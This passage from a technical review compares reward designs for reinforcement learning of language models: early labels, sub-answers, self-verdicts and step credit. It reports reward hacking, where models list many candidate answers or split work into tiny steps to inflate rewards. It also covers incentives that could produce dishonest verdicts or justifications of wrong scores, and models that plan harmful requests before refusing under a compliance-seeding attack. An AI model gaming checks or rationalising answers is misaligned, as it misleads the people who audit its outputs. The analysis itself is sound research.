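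Given the query "Why do plants need light?" and a page about photosynthesis, the model first writes 3. In steps 4 to 8 of the trace, it considers whether the page is irrelevant, weak, strong, premium or official, and boxes the answers no, no, yes, yes and no. After a short synthesis, it writes 3 again.

The reward is a product of three checks and a weighted sum:

$$R = I_{\text{format}} \cdot I_{\text{agree}} \cdot I_{\text{logic}} \cdot (0.72\,R_{\text{result}} + 0.28\,R_{\text{trace}})$$

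Each $I$ is 1 if the output passes the check and 0 if it fails:

- The format check requires all nine steps and the boxes.
- The agreement check requires the first and final scores to match.
- The logic check works out a score from the boxed answers in steps 4 to 8, and requires it to match both the model's score and the experts' score.

$R_{\text{result}}$ is 1 if the score is right and otherwise a penalty that grows with the distance from the right score. $R_{\text{trace}}$ has its full value whenever the logic check passes.

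If the formula is taken literally, the weights have no effect. An output that passes the logic check must have the right score, so both parts of the sum are 1 and the total reward is 1. An output that fails any check gets 0. The penalty for distance therefore never applies, and a model that writes 2 when the right score is 3 gets the same reward as one that writes 0. The published settings also list a penalty of −1 for format errors, which is missing from the formula, so the software may have worked somewhat differently.

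Under this formula, the model gains nothing by correcting itself. If the first score is wrong, repeating it fails the logic check and changing it fails the agreement check. The reward is zero whatever the model writes next, so on average it does not train the later tokens. If the first score is right, the model earns the reward only by filling in boxes that lead to the same score and then repeating it. So after the first score, the reward can only train the model to confirm it.

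If the first score is right 70% of the time, a model that always confirms it earns an average reward of 0.70. Another model changes 10% of its right scores to wrong ones but corrects 30% of its wrong scores. Its final score is right 72% of the time, but it earns only 0.63 because the checks reject every correction. *VideoAuto-R1*, by contrast, still rewarded a right final answer after a wrong first one.

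The boxed answers do little to prevent a model from copying its first score. In the photosynthesis example, they nearly restate the score, since "premium" is the highest grade with a yes and corresponds to 3. A model could fill them in from its first score without looking at the page again. The SFT examples probably encouraged agreement too, because Zhang and colleagues removed any whose boxed conclusions or final answer conflicted with the correct label.

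Copying doesn't make the first token less accurate, and live ranking needs only that token. But copying makes the trace less useful for auditing, because the model may generate a justification for a wrong score as readily as for a right one. Zhang and colleagues don't report a run without the agreement check or one in which the model reasons before scoring, so how much copying the check causes is unknown.

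### What each part of the training added

Zhang and colleagues first trained the model with SFT on 150,000 expert-labeled examples, for which DeepSeek-R1 had written the traces. They then compared plain GRPO with a version that multiplied the advantage by 10 on the first score and the boxed answers, and by 5 on the final score. The last version also added an SFT loss during reinforcement learning.

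The test pairs came from general search logs and from rare queries with fewer than three page views a month. "Exact" is the share of pages with the right score. "Ranking" is the share of page pairs in the right order when the order is based on the first token's probabilities.

| Model | General: exact | General: ranking | Rare: exact | Rare: ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72B, score only | 68.53 | 82.32 | 65.36 | 72.40 |
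| 32B, SFT | 70.34 | 79.43 | 65.03 | 72.06 |
| 32B, SFT then GRPO | 72.75 | 82.11 | 65.10 | 71.49 |
| Same, with extra weight on labels | 73.06 | 81.89 | 66.66 | 71.83 |
| Same, with added SFT loss | 73.07 | 82.40 | 66.49 | 73.43 |

GRPO improved exact accuracy by 2.4 points on general queries. With 14,625 test pairs, sampling error is unlikely to explain that gain, so reinforcement learning can improve a label-first classifier. On rare queries, the gain was only 0.1 points. More SFT might also have helped, but Zhang and colleagues don't report that control. The reward covered the first score, the trace and the final score together, so the result doesn't show the effect of rewarding the early label alone.

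The extra weight on label tokens added only 0.3 points on general queries, which could easily be chance. It added 1.6 points on rare queries, but that test set was about a quarter of the size. The weighting strengthens the learning signal but doesn't correct its errors. Suppose 5 of 8 rollouts start with the right score, but 2 of them go wrong in the trace. The 3 successful rollouts get an advantage of +1.29 and the other 5 get −0.77. The tenfold weight on label tokens then strongly penalizes two first scores that were right.

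The label-first format also made it easier to train a smaller, faster model. A 0.6-billion-parameter student of the 32-billion-parameter model reached 70.9% exact accuracy on general queries, compared with 68.5% for a student of the larger score-only model.

### When a reward makes the first token overconfident

The added SFT loss addresses a conflict between accuracy and useful probabilities. Suppose reviewers mark 70% of comments like the one about the street as violations, and the model can't tell which ones. If it writes *violation* with probability $p$, its average label reward is

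$$0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$$

If 70% of similar inputs are violations and the model outputs the violation label with probability $p$, the expected label reward is highest at $p = 1$, while the SFT loss is lowest at $p = 0.7$. A label reward therefore pushes the model toward certainty in its first token even when the right label is uncertain.

That does no harm if the operator only needs the most likely label. But a moderation team that sets thresholds needs to distinguish a 70% case from a 99% case, and a search engine needs to rank two pages that both deserve a 2. Zhang and colleagues found this problem when training with plain GRPO. Classification kept improving, but ranking accuracy fell sharply after about 20,000 samples as the model's probabilities became more extreme. When they added an SFT loss, with a weight of 0.15 at first and 0.05 by the end, both kept rising.

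The effect was smaller in the final tests. Adding the SFT loss improved ranking by 0.5 points on general queries and 1.6 on rare ones. Even without it, GRPO still ranked better than the SFT model on general queries. Zhang and colleagues attribute differences between the training curves and the final tests to different inference software.

They also hoped that the SFT loss would stop the model from forgetting rare rules, but the results offer little support for this. Macro-F1, which weights all five scores equally, was lower with the full method than with plain GRPO on both general queries (69.40 vs. 70.08) and rare queries (67.23 vs. 68.91).

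### A filter that reasons before giving two labels

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *GSPR*, chose the opposite order for a safety filter. The model reads a list of policies, reasons about the text, gives a verdict of safe or unsafe, and then names the category. The reward is

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times (0.55\,R_{\text{verdict}} + 0.45\,R_{\text{category}})$$

A badly formatted output gets no reward, even if both labels are right. The format check also covers repetition and switching between languages, and it halves the reward if the model writes too much after its reasoning.

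In one ablation, Li and colleagues changed only the weights on the two labels. They started from a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned the format from 1,383 worked examples.

| Training | Verdict accuracy | Category accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 81.89% | 68.37% |
| GRPO, reward for the verdict only | 86.99% | 72.40% |
| GRPO, weights 0.6 and 0.4 | 87.05% | 78.69% |
| GRPO, reward for the category only | 86.34% | 78.74% |

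The category comes after the verdict, so rewarding the verdict can't train the category directly. Category accuracy still rose by 4 points when the verdict was rewarded, probably because better reasoning helped with both labels. Rewarding the category as well added another 6 points without reducing verdict accuracy. Rewarding only the category improved the verdict almost as much as rewarding the verdict itself. This fits the derivation, because the category reward also trains the reasoning and verdict that precede the category, and a correct category implies a correct verdict.

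In the larger comparison, with RSafe, another reasoning-first filter, most of the gain came from a new prompt but could easily be credited to the reward. Trained on the same data, RSafe reached a category accuracy of 30.17%, compared with 78.32% for the full *GSPR* method. Combining RSafe's rewards with the new prompt, which lists the relevant policies and asks for a category, raised accuracy to 67.34%, about three-quarters of the full gain.

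Even when the model reasoned first, its label didn't always match its reasoning. Two students inspected 80 of the filter's errors, and in 10 of them the reasoning supported one label but the model gave another.

The reasoning also became much shorter during training. Outputs averaged 291 words after the worked examples and 34 after GRPO, while both kinds of accuracy improved. This weakens the speed argument for answering first. At about 60 tokens per second, the rate of Han and colleagues' system, generating 34 words would take less than a second instead of nearly nine. That might be fast enough to moderate a comment before it appears, but it is still roughly ten times as long as a one-token decision would take.

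## Experiments that reward several checkable steps

Some questions break into parts with known answers. To answer "Who was mayor of the city where this novel's author was born?", a model has to find the author, then the city, then the mayor. Under outcome-only reward, a rollout that gets the author and the city right but the mayor wrong gets the same reward as one that starts with the wrong author. A program that has all three answers can distinguish these rollouts by checking each step.

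### Paying for sub-answers only when the final answer is right

Xie, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Interleaved Reasoning for Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, had models alternate between reasoning and short answers. They prompted the models to state a partial answer as soon as they were confident of one, then reason further. They trained the models on questions that chain three or four facts and on Knights and Knaves puzzles, where the solver works out which characters are lying.

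A valid format earned 1 point and an invalid one −1. A correct final answer earned 2 and a wrong one −1.5. Correct intermediate answers earned up to 0.5 more, but only under three conditions:

- The final answer was correct.
- The format was valid.
- Accuracy on the current training batch had not fallen by 5 points or more since the previous batch.

Xie and colleagues tried three ways of dividing the 0.5. All-or-none pays only for a complete set of correct intermediate answers, and partial credit pays the same for each correct one. The time-discounted scheme pays in full for a complete set. Otherwise, it gives each correct answer a share divided by the number of the step in which it first appears. For a question with three intermediate answers, the schemes pay as follows:

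| Correct intermediate answers | All-or-none | Partial credit | Time-discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| First and second | 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| First only | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Third only | 0 | 0.17 | 0.06 |

The next table gives the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with PPO. The average also covers MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Training | Logic puzzles | Chained facts | Graduate science (GPQA) | Hard mathematics (MATH) | Average of five tests |
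|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, then one answer; outcome and format rewards | 34.2 | 67.5 | 32.8 | 32.3 | 42.0 |
| Interleaved, sub-answers unrewarded | 35.7 | 70.0 | 30.8 | 28.8 | 41.6 |
| Interleaved, rewarded without conditions | 31.3 | 64.0 | 30.3 | 29.3 | 39.2 |
| Conditional, partial credit | 49.8 | 69.0 | 46.5 | 29.8 | 47.8 |
| Conditional, all-or-none | 51.3 | 69.5 | 47.5 | 30.8 | 48.9 |
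| Conditional, time-discounted | 53.3 | 71.0 | 48.9 | 31.3 | 50.1 |

Asking for sub-answers without rewarding them barely changed average accuracy, but users saw a first answer 17% of the way through the output instead of 88%. The conditional reward then raised average accuracy by 8.5 points. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the time-discounted version averaged 74.3%, versus 70.3% for ordinary training. It also beat ordinary training by 4.0 points on the small model when GRPO replaced PPO.

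The gains were uneven. Logic puzzles and GPQA account for almost nine-tenths of the small model's improvement over ordinary training, and its score on MATH fell by a point. The puzzles were part of the training, but GPQA was not, and practice on the puzzles seems unlikely to teach graduate science. The reward may have brought out a better way of working through multiple-choice questions. Xie and colleagues also reported the checkpoint with the highest test score for each method, which inflates all the scores and can favor a run that fluctuates more. The three conditional schemes differ by at most 2.3 points on about 1,100 test questions, which is too little to establish that giving earlier steps larger rewards is better.

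### What the conditions change

The gap between the conditional and unconditional rewards is much larger, at least 8.6 points. Xie and colleagues suggest that an unconditional reward makes it harder to tell which actions deserve credit, and that training may favor local correctness over the final answer.

The reward values above show how that could happen. Suppose one method always gets the intermediate answers right but gets the final answer right only 40% of the time, while a second method gets no reward for intermediate answers but is right more often at the end. If both use a valid format, the unconditional bonus favors the first method unless the second gets the final answer right about 54% of the time. If the bonus is given only when the final answer is correct, the second method needs only 46%, so the condition reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it.

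Making the bonus depend on the final answer also changes which tokens it trains. The effect of an unconditional label reward on the tokens after the label averages to zero. With the condition, a correct final answer after a full set of correct intermediate answers is worth 2.5 points instead of 2, so the bonus also trains the later reasoning.

The drawback of the conditional bonus is that a failed rollout gets no reward for its correct parts. When every final answer in a group is wrong, every rollout's bonus is zero, and those are the groups where an ordinary label reward could add the most. The improvement in Xie and colleagues' experiment must therefore have come from distinguishing among successful rollouts, not from rewarding good beginnings in failed ones. Their unconditional run dropped all the conditions at once, so we don't know how much the batch-accuracy condition mattered.

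The check on each sub-answer also had to be strict. In an early version, the program accepted any sub-answer that contained the correct text, and the models learned to list many candidates to raise the chance of including the right one. Xie and colleagues then switched to exact matching.

### Sub-answers before or after the rest of the reasoning

Xie and colleagues also trained a version that did all its reasoning first, then listed its intermediate answers, then gave the final answer. This comparison comes close to the missing experiment on order because it varies both where the checkable items appear and whether they earn a reward. The scores are the small model's averages over four tests.

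| Position of the intermediate answers | Unrewarded | Rewarded | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between stretches of reasoning | 34.6 | 44.9 | 10.3 |
| After all the reasoning | 31.7 | 33.1 | 1.4 |

The model can build the rest of its reasoning on a correct sub-answer in the middle, which it can't do when the sub-answer comes at the end. The large gain suggests that this indirect benefit mattered more than how much of the reasoning the reward could train directly. The derivation alone might suggest the opposite result, because a reward at the end can train all the reasoning.

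Xie and colleagues observed a related pattern on harder puzzles. They trained on puzzles with three to five characters and tested on puzzles with up to eight, and the lead over ordinary training grew with the number of characters. Each deduction depends on earlier ones, so an early mistake affects more of the later steps when the chain is longer.

This is the best evidence so far that the position of a rewarded item matters, but it comes from one small model. Because each sub-answer follows some reasoning of its own, the result supports checking a conclusion as soon as the model has worked it out, but provides little evidence about a label written before any reasoning.

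### Telling the tag from its reward

Von Klinski and Schall tested what the rewarded tags for order, family and genus added to their bird classifier by comparing it with a GRPO model rewarded only for the final decision. Both models started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which takes images and text as input.

| Pairs of birds | Final decision only | With rewards for order, family and genus |
|---|---|---|
| Look alike, distantly related | 72.1 | 79.4 |
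| Same species | 83.7 | 83.7 |
| Same genus, different species | 89.6 | 91.7 |
| Same family, order or class only | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| All pairs | 89.8 | 91.7 |

The test set held about 15% of the 3,166 pairs, so the overall gain of 1.9 points amounts to fewer than ten pairs. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The larger gain on look-alikes fits the purpose of the tags, because naming two different families rules out a match even when the plumage is similar. But that gain was measured on only a small part of a small test set.

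A variant that only marked each level as "same" or "different" reached 91.1%, so most of the gain, if it is real, did not require the names. These simpler tags are close to the final answer, because two birds from different families can't belong to the same species.

The method helped more when von Klinski and Schall had the model judge whether two photographs showed the same individual animal. For gorillas, the intermediate tag was one of five classes based on age and sex, and accuracy rose from 71.2% to 78.2%. For chimpanzees, it was an age group, and accuracy rose from 78.6% to 87.4%. An infant and an adult male are not the same gorilla, so correct tags can rule out a match in many pairs. The test sets contained hundreds or thousands of pairs, but these came from a limited number of animals (the full collections had 108 gorillas and 90 chimpanzees), so the results are less certain than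 they would be with that many independent pairs.

None of these comparisons separates the effect of writing the tags from the effect of being rewarded for them. The baseline wrote a brief visual summary averaging 121 tokens, while the model with intermediate rewards wrote 319 tokens with a separate analysis for each level. A third model, required to fill in the same tags but not rewarded for their content, would isolate the effect of the reward. Xie and colleagues ran that kind of control and found that the unrewarded structure did not improve accuracy. An SFT version of the bird model wrote longer outputs, at 351 tokens, but scored only 72.8%, so length alone doesn't explain the result, though this doesn't show what unrewarded tags would do under GRPO.

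Von Klinski and Schall take the close agreement between correct tags and correct decisions as evidence that the decisions depend on the tags. But easy pairs would produce the same agreement even if the decisions didn't depend on the tags. On pairs from the same species, the genus tag was right 74.2% of the time and the decision 88.2%, so the model reached the right decision after a wrong tag in at least 14% of these pairs. In those cases, it may have named the same wrong genus for both birds, which would still support the answer "same species".

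### Rewarding a judgment alongside the answer

A checkable step can also be a judgment about the model's own work. Han, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models*, trained models to write a solution, then a critique ending in a verdict of T or F, then a revision if the verdict was F. A program can check the verdict without extra annotation because the solution's correctness is already known.

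After SFT on examples in this format, training had two stages. Stage I gave 1 point for a correct initial answer, 1 for a correct verdict on it and 0.1 for the format. A mask excluded the revision from the update. Stage II removed the mask and rewarded the final answer and the effect of the revision.

The scores below are averages over eight tests, five of them in mathematics.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama3.1-8B |
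|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 46.60 | 39.03 | 31.63 |
| SFT on long reasoning, then GRPO | 46.72 | 38.98 | 33.43 |
| Structured SFT | 39.16 | 26.53 | 29.22 |
| Structured SFT, then Stage I | 43.92 | 34.72 | 33.45 |
| Structured SFT, then Stages I and II | 48.03 | 39.75 | 34.25 |

Rewarding the initial answer and its verdict recovered much of the accuracy lost to SFT, but accuracy on both Qwen models remained below that of plain GRPO. The full method scored 0.7 to 2.6 points higher than GRPO and 0.8 to 1.3 points higher than the more similar baseline, which had its own round of SFT.

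The verdicts improved far more than the answers. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of correct verdicts on mathematics rose from 71.7% after SFT to 87.1% after Stage I. This gain didn't come only from calling more answers wrong, which can raise the share because most answers on hard tests are wrong. Of the answers the model called right, the share that were right rose from 50% to 75%, while the share of right answers it recognized as right fell only from 84% to 76%.

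Adding the answer and verdict rewards with equal weights can cancel the reward for a correct answer. Suppose a problem is so hard that the model writes F as its verdict after every attempt. A wrong answer earns 0 for accuracy and 1 for the verdict, while a right answer earns 1 for accuracy and 0 for the verdict. Every rollout gets the same total, so the model learns nothing from the attempt that succeeded. A larger weight on the answer reward would give that attempt a higher total than the others.

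The Stage II reward can also discourage an honest verdict. A correct final answer receives 1 point, and the reward subtracts 0.1 for a successful correction, 0.3 for an unsuccessful one, and 0.5 for a needless or harmful revision. The model therefore scores 0.9 if it fixes a wrong answer, −0.3 if it tries and fails, and 0 if it leaves the answer alone. If it has less than a one-in-four chance of fixing the answer, it scores higher on average by writing T and stopping. Han and colleagues measured the verdicts after Stage I, so we can't tell from their figures whether this happened.

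On all three models, the staged training also did better than a single stage that rewarded only the final answer. Because this comparison changed both the rewards and the schedule, it supports the combination but doesn't show that the answer and verdict need to be trained before the revision.

### Paying more for recognizing harm earlier

Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, made the timing of a judgment part of the reward. Some models refuse a harmful request in their final answer after reasoning at length about how to carry it out. Zhou and colleagues' method, SARA, gives a higher reward the earlier the reasoning recognizes the harm. If the first such sentence has $k$ sentences before it and the reasoning contains $N$ sentences, the timing reward is

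$$R_{\text{early}} = 1 - \frac{k}{N}$$

In 20 sentences of reasoning, recognition in the opening sentence earns 1, recognition in the sixth earns 0.75, and no recognition earns 0.

Another language model, GPT-oss-safeguard-20B, judges which sentences count, because no simple rule can. A sentence counts only if it identifies the harmful intent and uses that to refuse, stop or redirect, so a passing remark about danger followed by compliance doesn't count. The judge agreed with humans 95% of the time. For harmful requests, half the total reward comes from the safety of the final answer and half from the timing reward multiplied by the overall safety of the reasoning. A separate safety model supplies both safety scores. For harmless requests, the model is rewarded only for not refusing.

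Zhou and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter model on ordinary harmful requests and under an attack that starts its reasoning with text leading toward compliance. "Recognition" is the share of outputs whose reasoning contains at least one sentence that meets the judge's standard.

| Reward for harmful requests | Attack: recognition | Attack: safe answers | Ordinary: recognition | Ordinary: safe answers |
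|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 57.8 | 99.4 | 71.0 | 98.8 |
| Early recognition only | 71.6 | 93.3 | 71.4 | 87.4 |
| Full SARA reward | 75.1 | 97.4 | 72.8 | 95.4 |

Under attack, the timing reward made recognition much more common. On ordinary requests it made almost no difference, and rewarding only early recognition left many more unsafe answers than rewarding the answer. Recognizing the harm early evidently didn't guarantee a safe answer. Even with the full reward, answer safety was 2.0 points lower under attack and 3.4 points lower on ordinary requests.

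The same judge rewarded recognition during training and measured it afterwards, so some of the improvement may come from the trained model learning to write sentences that this judge scores highly. A different model measured the safety of the final answers, so the small losses in safety are easier to trust than the large gains in recognition.

The formula also rewards length. If the model recognizes the harm in its third sentence, it earns 0.5 for writing four sentences in total and 0.9 for writing 20. Dividing by a fixed number of sentences would remove that incentive.

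### Crediting the good part of a solution

Mathematical reasoning seldom comes with a label for each step, so Liu and colleagues, in *Save the Good Prefix*, used a process reward model, a separate network that scores each step. Their method, VPPO, treats the first step that scores below 0.8 as the first error. In a failed solution, the text before that step gets half the credit of a fully correct solution, and the rest gets none. The method then subtracts the group average, which usually makes the faulty part less likely.

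VPPO averaged 35.4% across eight mathematics tests on Qwen3-4B-Base, compared with 33.7% for GRPO. Its average was also higher on the 8-billion-parameter base model (38.0% versus 36.6%) and on an instruction-tuned 4-billion-parameter model (44.8% versus 42.9%).

Another baseline, an existing method, averages the step scores, mixes them with the reward for the final answer, and gives every token the resulting total. It did worse than plain GRPO on all three models, by 1.4 to 3.1 points. This fits the argument against giving every token the same summed reward, but the two methods also use the scores differently, so where the credit goes isn't the only thing that changed.

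Models trained with VPPO also learned a shortcut. The program recognized steps by markers such as "Step 4", and the models split their work into many tiny steps, which moved more text ahead of the first error. Liu and colleagues stopped rewarding the last tokens before the error, leaving out as many tokens as the question contained. This greatly reduced the splitting.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO-VPS*, do without the separate scoring network. They divide a finished solution into segments, append the known correct answer at each boundary, and measure the probability that the model gives it. If a segment raises this probability from 30% to 50%, its tokens get an extra advantage equal to the 0.2 increase times a weight of 1.2. Tokens in a segment that lowers the probability lose advantage.

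This raised average accuracy on four mathematics tests from 41.0% to 43.6% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 51.2% to 52.3% for a 7-billion-parameter one, and it shortened the solutions by 11% to 14%. The extra credit, which is based on the rise in the model's confidence, helped only when added to the outcome reward. On MATH, the smaller model scored 72.0% with both signals, 68.8% with outcome reward alone and 50.1% with the segment signal alone.

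### What sampled continuations cost

Developers can also judge a half-finished solution by having the model complete it several times. If three of four completions succeed when started just before a step, but only one of four succeeds when started just after it, the step probably made the solution worse. Singh and colleagues tested this kind of process reward on mathematics problems and measured how much computation it used.

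They cut each solution at five points and sampled four continuations from each point, for a total of 20 per solution. These continuations took 91% of all generated tokens. The same number of tokens allowed 584 updates with outcome-only GRPO and 50 with the process reward.

The result for Qwen2.5-1.5B depended entirely on what Singh and colleagues held equal:

| What both methods had in equal amounts | Process reward compared with outcome-only GRPO |
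|---|---|
| Updates | 1.5 points ahead |
| Training time | 7.8 points behind |
| Generated tokens | 14.3 points behind |

The gap in training time is smaller than the gap in tokens because the continuations can be generated in large batches and are never used for training. Using one continuation per cut instead of four reduced the deficits to 2.2 points at equal time and 6.8 at equal tokens. Singh and colleagues then gave four variants of the method as much training time as outcome-only GRPO needed to use its full token budget. All four trailed it, the closest two by 1.1 points.

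By contrast, a program can check a label, such as a bird's family, against a stored record with almost no computation, using only the output that the model has already written. Someone must still supply the correct labels, which is why Xie and colleagues trained on datasets that already included intermediate answers.

The label can still make outputs longer. The bird model with intermediate rewards generated 2.6 times as many tokens per output as its baseline, so the baseline could have trained on 2.6 times as many rollouts for the same number of tokens. The tagged model's 1.9-point lead comes from training both models for the same number of passes through the data. Singh and colleagues found that a lead measured this way disappeared when they compared models by tokens instead.

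### Which negative results apply to a cheap label

Removing the continuations didn't by itself make a process reward worthwhile. Singh and colleagues trained a small critic to predict success from the model's internal state, which required no extra generated tokens. At equal tokens, one form of the critic finished 0.4 points behind outcome-only GRPO and another finished 0.7 points ahead. Fitting the critic took time, and at equal training time both forms were slightly behind. This result applies only partly to stored labels, because the critic was trained on the same final-answer rewards that GRPO already used, while a stored label adds information about what is correct.

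The danger of too large a weight applies more directly to label rewards. In a separate experiment, Singh and colleagues added the process reward at different strengths. At low weights it performed about as well as outcome-only GRPO, but at a weight of 5 it lost 12.4 points. The reward's updates still agreed closely with an independent estimate of how to improve accuracy, but the model had drifted much further from its starting point and its word predictions had become less certain. This suggests that training pushed too hard on a useful signal. A correct label can be just as reliable a signal and still do harm if its weight is too high, although a mask that confines the reward to a few label tokens should limit the damage.

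That agreement also shows why an analysis of a single update can't replace a training run. When Singh and colleagues used such an analysis to predict accuracy, the predictions were 0.8 to 1.8 points too high for all five rewards they checked. The derivation for early labels likewise describes the direction of an update, so it can show which tokens the reward can train, but not how much accuracy a model will gain over hundreds of updates.

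Finally, a new reward has to be compared with a well-tuned baseline. Doubling the learning rate of outcome-only GRPO raised the accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B by 1.9 points with no new reward, though a constant doubled rate hurt Qwen2.5-1.5B. The gains of 1.9 points for bird tags, 1.4 to 1.9 for crediting correct beginnings, and 1.1 and 2.6 for tracking the model's confidence are all about that size. A better-tuned baseline might match some of them, but it would be less likely to match the 8 points that Xie and colleagues gained on their small model, or the 7 and 9 points that von Klinski and Schall gained on gorillas and chimpanzees.

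## Measurements of how early errors spread

Rewarding an early label makes sense if a mistake at the start tends to spoil the rest of the output. The benefit depends on three numbers. Let $p$ be the share of labels that are correct, $a$ the accuracy of the final answer after a correct label, and $b$ its accuracy after a wrong one. The overall accuracy of the answers is

$$p\,a + (1-p)\,b$$

Suppose the answer is right with probability $a = 0.9$ after a correct label and $b = 0.3$ after a wrong one. Raising label accuracy from 0.85 to 0.95 then raises answer accuracy from 0.81 to 0.87, because each extra point of label accuracy adds $a - b = 0.6$ points of answer accuracy. When 15% of labels are wrong, answer accuracy is 9 points lower than it would be with perfect labels.

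Comparing good starts with bad ones across easy and hard problems exaggerates the gap between them. Researchers can avoid this by inserting an error into a good output, but a model may detect an inserted error more easily than one of its own.

### Faulty first steps

*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of both kinds of error in models that write long chains of thought. In the first test, two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters wrote 64 solutions to each of 60 AIME problems. The researchers counted everything before the first "Alternatively" as the first step, and also had the model answer immediately after it. The smaller model's full solutions were on average 40 points less accurate when this immediate answer was wrong than when it was right. The gap was 43 points on hard problems and 33 on easier ones, so difficulty can't explain all of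 it. The larger model showed the same pattern.

However, a correct but unfinished first step can also lead to a wrong immediate answer, so the 40 points partly measure how close the model already was to a solution.

In the second test, Liao and colleagues inserted an error. They took the explanation from a correct solution, removed the sentences that stated the answer, and used the rest as the model's first step. In another version, they changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared in the working. The model then continued from "Alternatively".

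| Model | Accuracy after the correct step | Accuracy after the altered step | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.8% | 28.5% | 66.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% | 34.4 |

The first model wrote only about 1,000 more tokens after either version, while the second wrote about 8,000. The second model, which reconsidered at length, gained less from a correct start and lost less from a wrong one. Both gaps are probably larger than a wrong label would cause, because the altered step was a complete solution with one wrong number, which is more persuasive than a one-word label.

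For the third test, Liao and colleagues collected first steps that were hard to recover from. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote faulty first steps for competition problems, and the researchers kept only those from which neither it nor a model twice its size reached the right answer. Eight open models then continued from one such step for each of 53 problems. Compared with starting from scratch, most lost between 3.7 and 11.4 points of accuracy, or two to six problems. The largest, Qwen3-235B-A22B, lost nothing. These losses are small for first steps chosen to be hard to recover from, but the problems were also very hard, so the models had less accuracy to lose. A model that starts from scratch may also make the same early mistake.

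Liao and colleagues also used the start of each solution to save computation. They generated 64 openings of 512 tokens, scored them with a process reward model, and finished only the best 16. A majority vote among those 16 was about as accurate as a vote among 64 complete solutions and used less than 30% of the tokens. Openings of 256 tokens worked less well, probably because they gave the reward model too little to judge. A label is much shorter, but a program can check it by comparing it with a stored answer.

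### Training only the beginning

In *Well Begun, Half Done*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025) took four correct and four incorrect solutions to each problem, cut each one after 15% of its tokens, and had the model write eight continuations. Beginnings from incorrect solutions lowered accuracy by up to 27.5 points, and beginnings from correct ones raised it by up to 20.2. Adding "wait" or "however" after a beginning from an incorrect solution, to encourage the model to reconsider, recovered at most 9.2 points. They call this the "Beginning Lock-in Effect".

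This comparison controls for difficulty better than the one based on natural first steps, because each problem supplied both kinds of beginning. But Sun and colleagues sorted the beginnings by how the solutions ended and did not check the beginnings themselves for errors. A beginning can be free of mistakes and still commit the model to an approach it can't complete.

The training method PPPO updates only the beginning of each output by masking all later tokens. The model writes eight solutions to a problem, then eight new continuations from the beginning of each one. The reward for a beginning is the number of correct answers among its eight continuations and the original solution. The trained part starts at 15% of the output and grows to 35% as progress stalls.

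The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics and science tests. DAPO is a refined version of GRPO.

| Model | GRPO | DAPO | PPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 43.93 | 46.52 | 51.58 |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.35 | 64.37 | 69.34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.40 | 68.85 | 74.30 |

Training improved the beginnings themselves. When a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, continued from beginnings written by the trained 4-billion-parameter model, its accuracy rose by up to 9 points. Beginnings written by the 4-billion-parameter model before training barely raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it.

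It is less clear that the gains came from concentrating on the beginning. When Sun and colleagues used one continuation per beginning instead of eight, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 60.46%, about the same as GRPO and below DAPO. That version also generated fewer outputs per step, so it isn't a fair test of whether updates should concentrate on the beginning. Still, the result suggests that much of the benefit comes from scoring each beginning accurately.

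PPPO also trains a longer beginning than a label reward would, at least 1,500 tokens in an output of 10,000. Its reward depends on how well each beginning worked out, so it can favor a good plan that has no stored label. PPPO's results therefore support training the start of an output, but they don't show that matching a stored label would be an adequate reward for it.

### A first token that hardly matters

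A token can come first and still have little effect on whether the answer is correct. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, Kim and No (2026) forced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to begin its solutions to GSM8K problems with different tokens. The most probable first token had an average probability of 0.653, and the twentieth most probable had about 0.000013. The model answered 87.69% of problems correctly when it began with the most probable token and 85.41% when it began with the twentieth. The ICML 2026 version of the study, *Where Rollouts Begin*, describes the first-token distribution as "sharply peaked yet correctness-decoupled".

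In the formula, the gap is about 2 points. If the other openings were all as bad as the twentieth, raising the probability of the most likely opening to 100% would improve accuracy by less than 1 point. These openings are words such as "First", "Let" and "To", which commit the model to almost nothing. *Violation* also comes first, but it is a claim that the rest of the output may rely on.

During training, Kim and No gave each group of rollouts several different first tokens, drawn evenly from the model's top candidates, instead of letting the model choose. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this raised GRPO's average on four mathematics tests from 37.58% to 43.82%. Three of those tests have only 30 or 40 problems, and the gain on the fourth, MATH-500, was 1.6 points. A control that left the first token out of the loss indicated that the benefit came from more varied rollouts. A label reward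 reduces this variety by concentrating the rollouts on one opening. That is desirable if only one label is right, but it could discard useful alternatives if several openings can lead to the answer.

### Errors that come later

Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, used Gemini 2.5 Pro to find the first error in failed solutions to difficult mathematics problems. More than 60% of these first errors came after the 50th step. A correct label at the start can't directly prevent such a late error, because everything the model wrote before it was already sound.

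This can be reconciled with lock-in because the solutions can run to hundreds of steps. In a 400-step solution, the 50th step is an eighth of the way through, within the first 15% that Sun and colleagues treated as the beginning. An error can therefore come early in a long solution but thousands of tokens after a label.

Yang, Bai and colleagues also tested what happens when the first error is removed. They used 334 problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed in all 128 attempts, and had it continue from different points:

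| Text before the continuation | Problems solved at least once | Correct continuations |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 40 | 0.098% |
| The correct steps before the first error | 31 | 0.073% |
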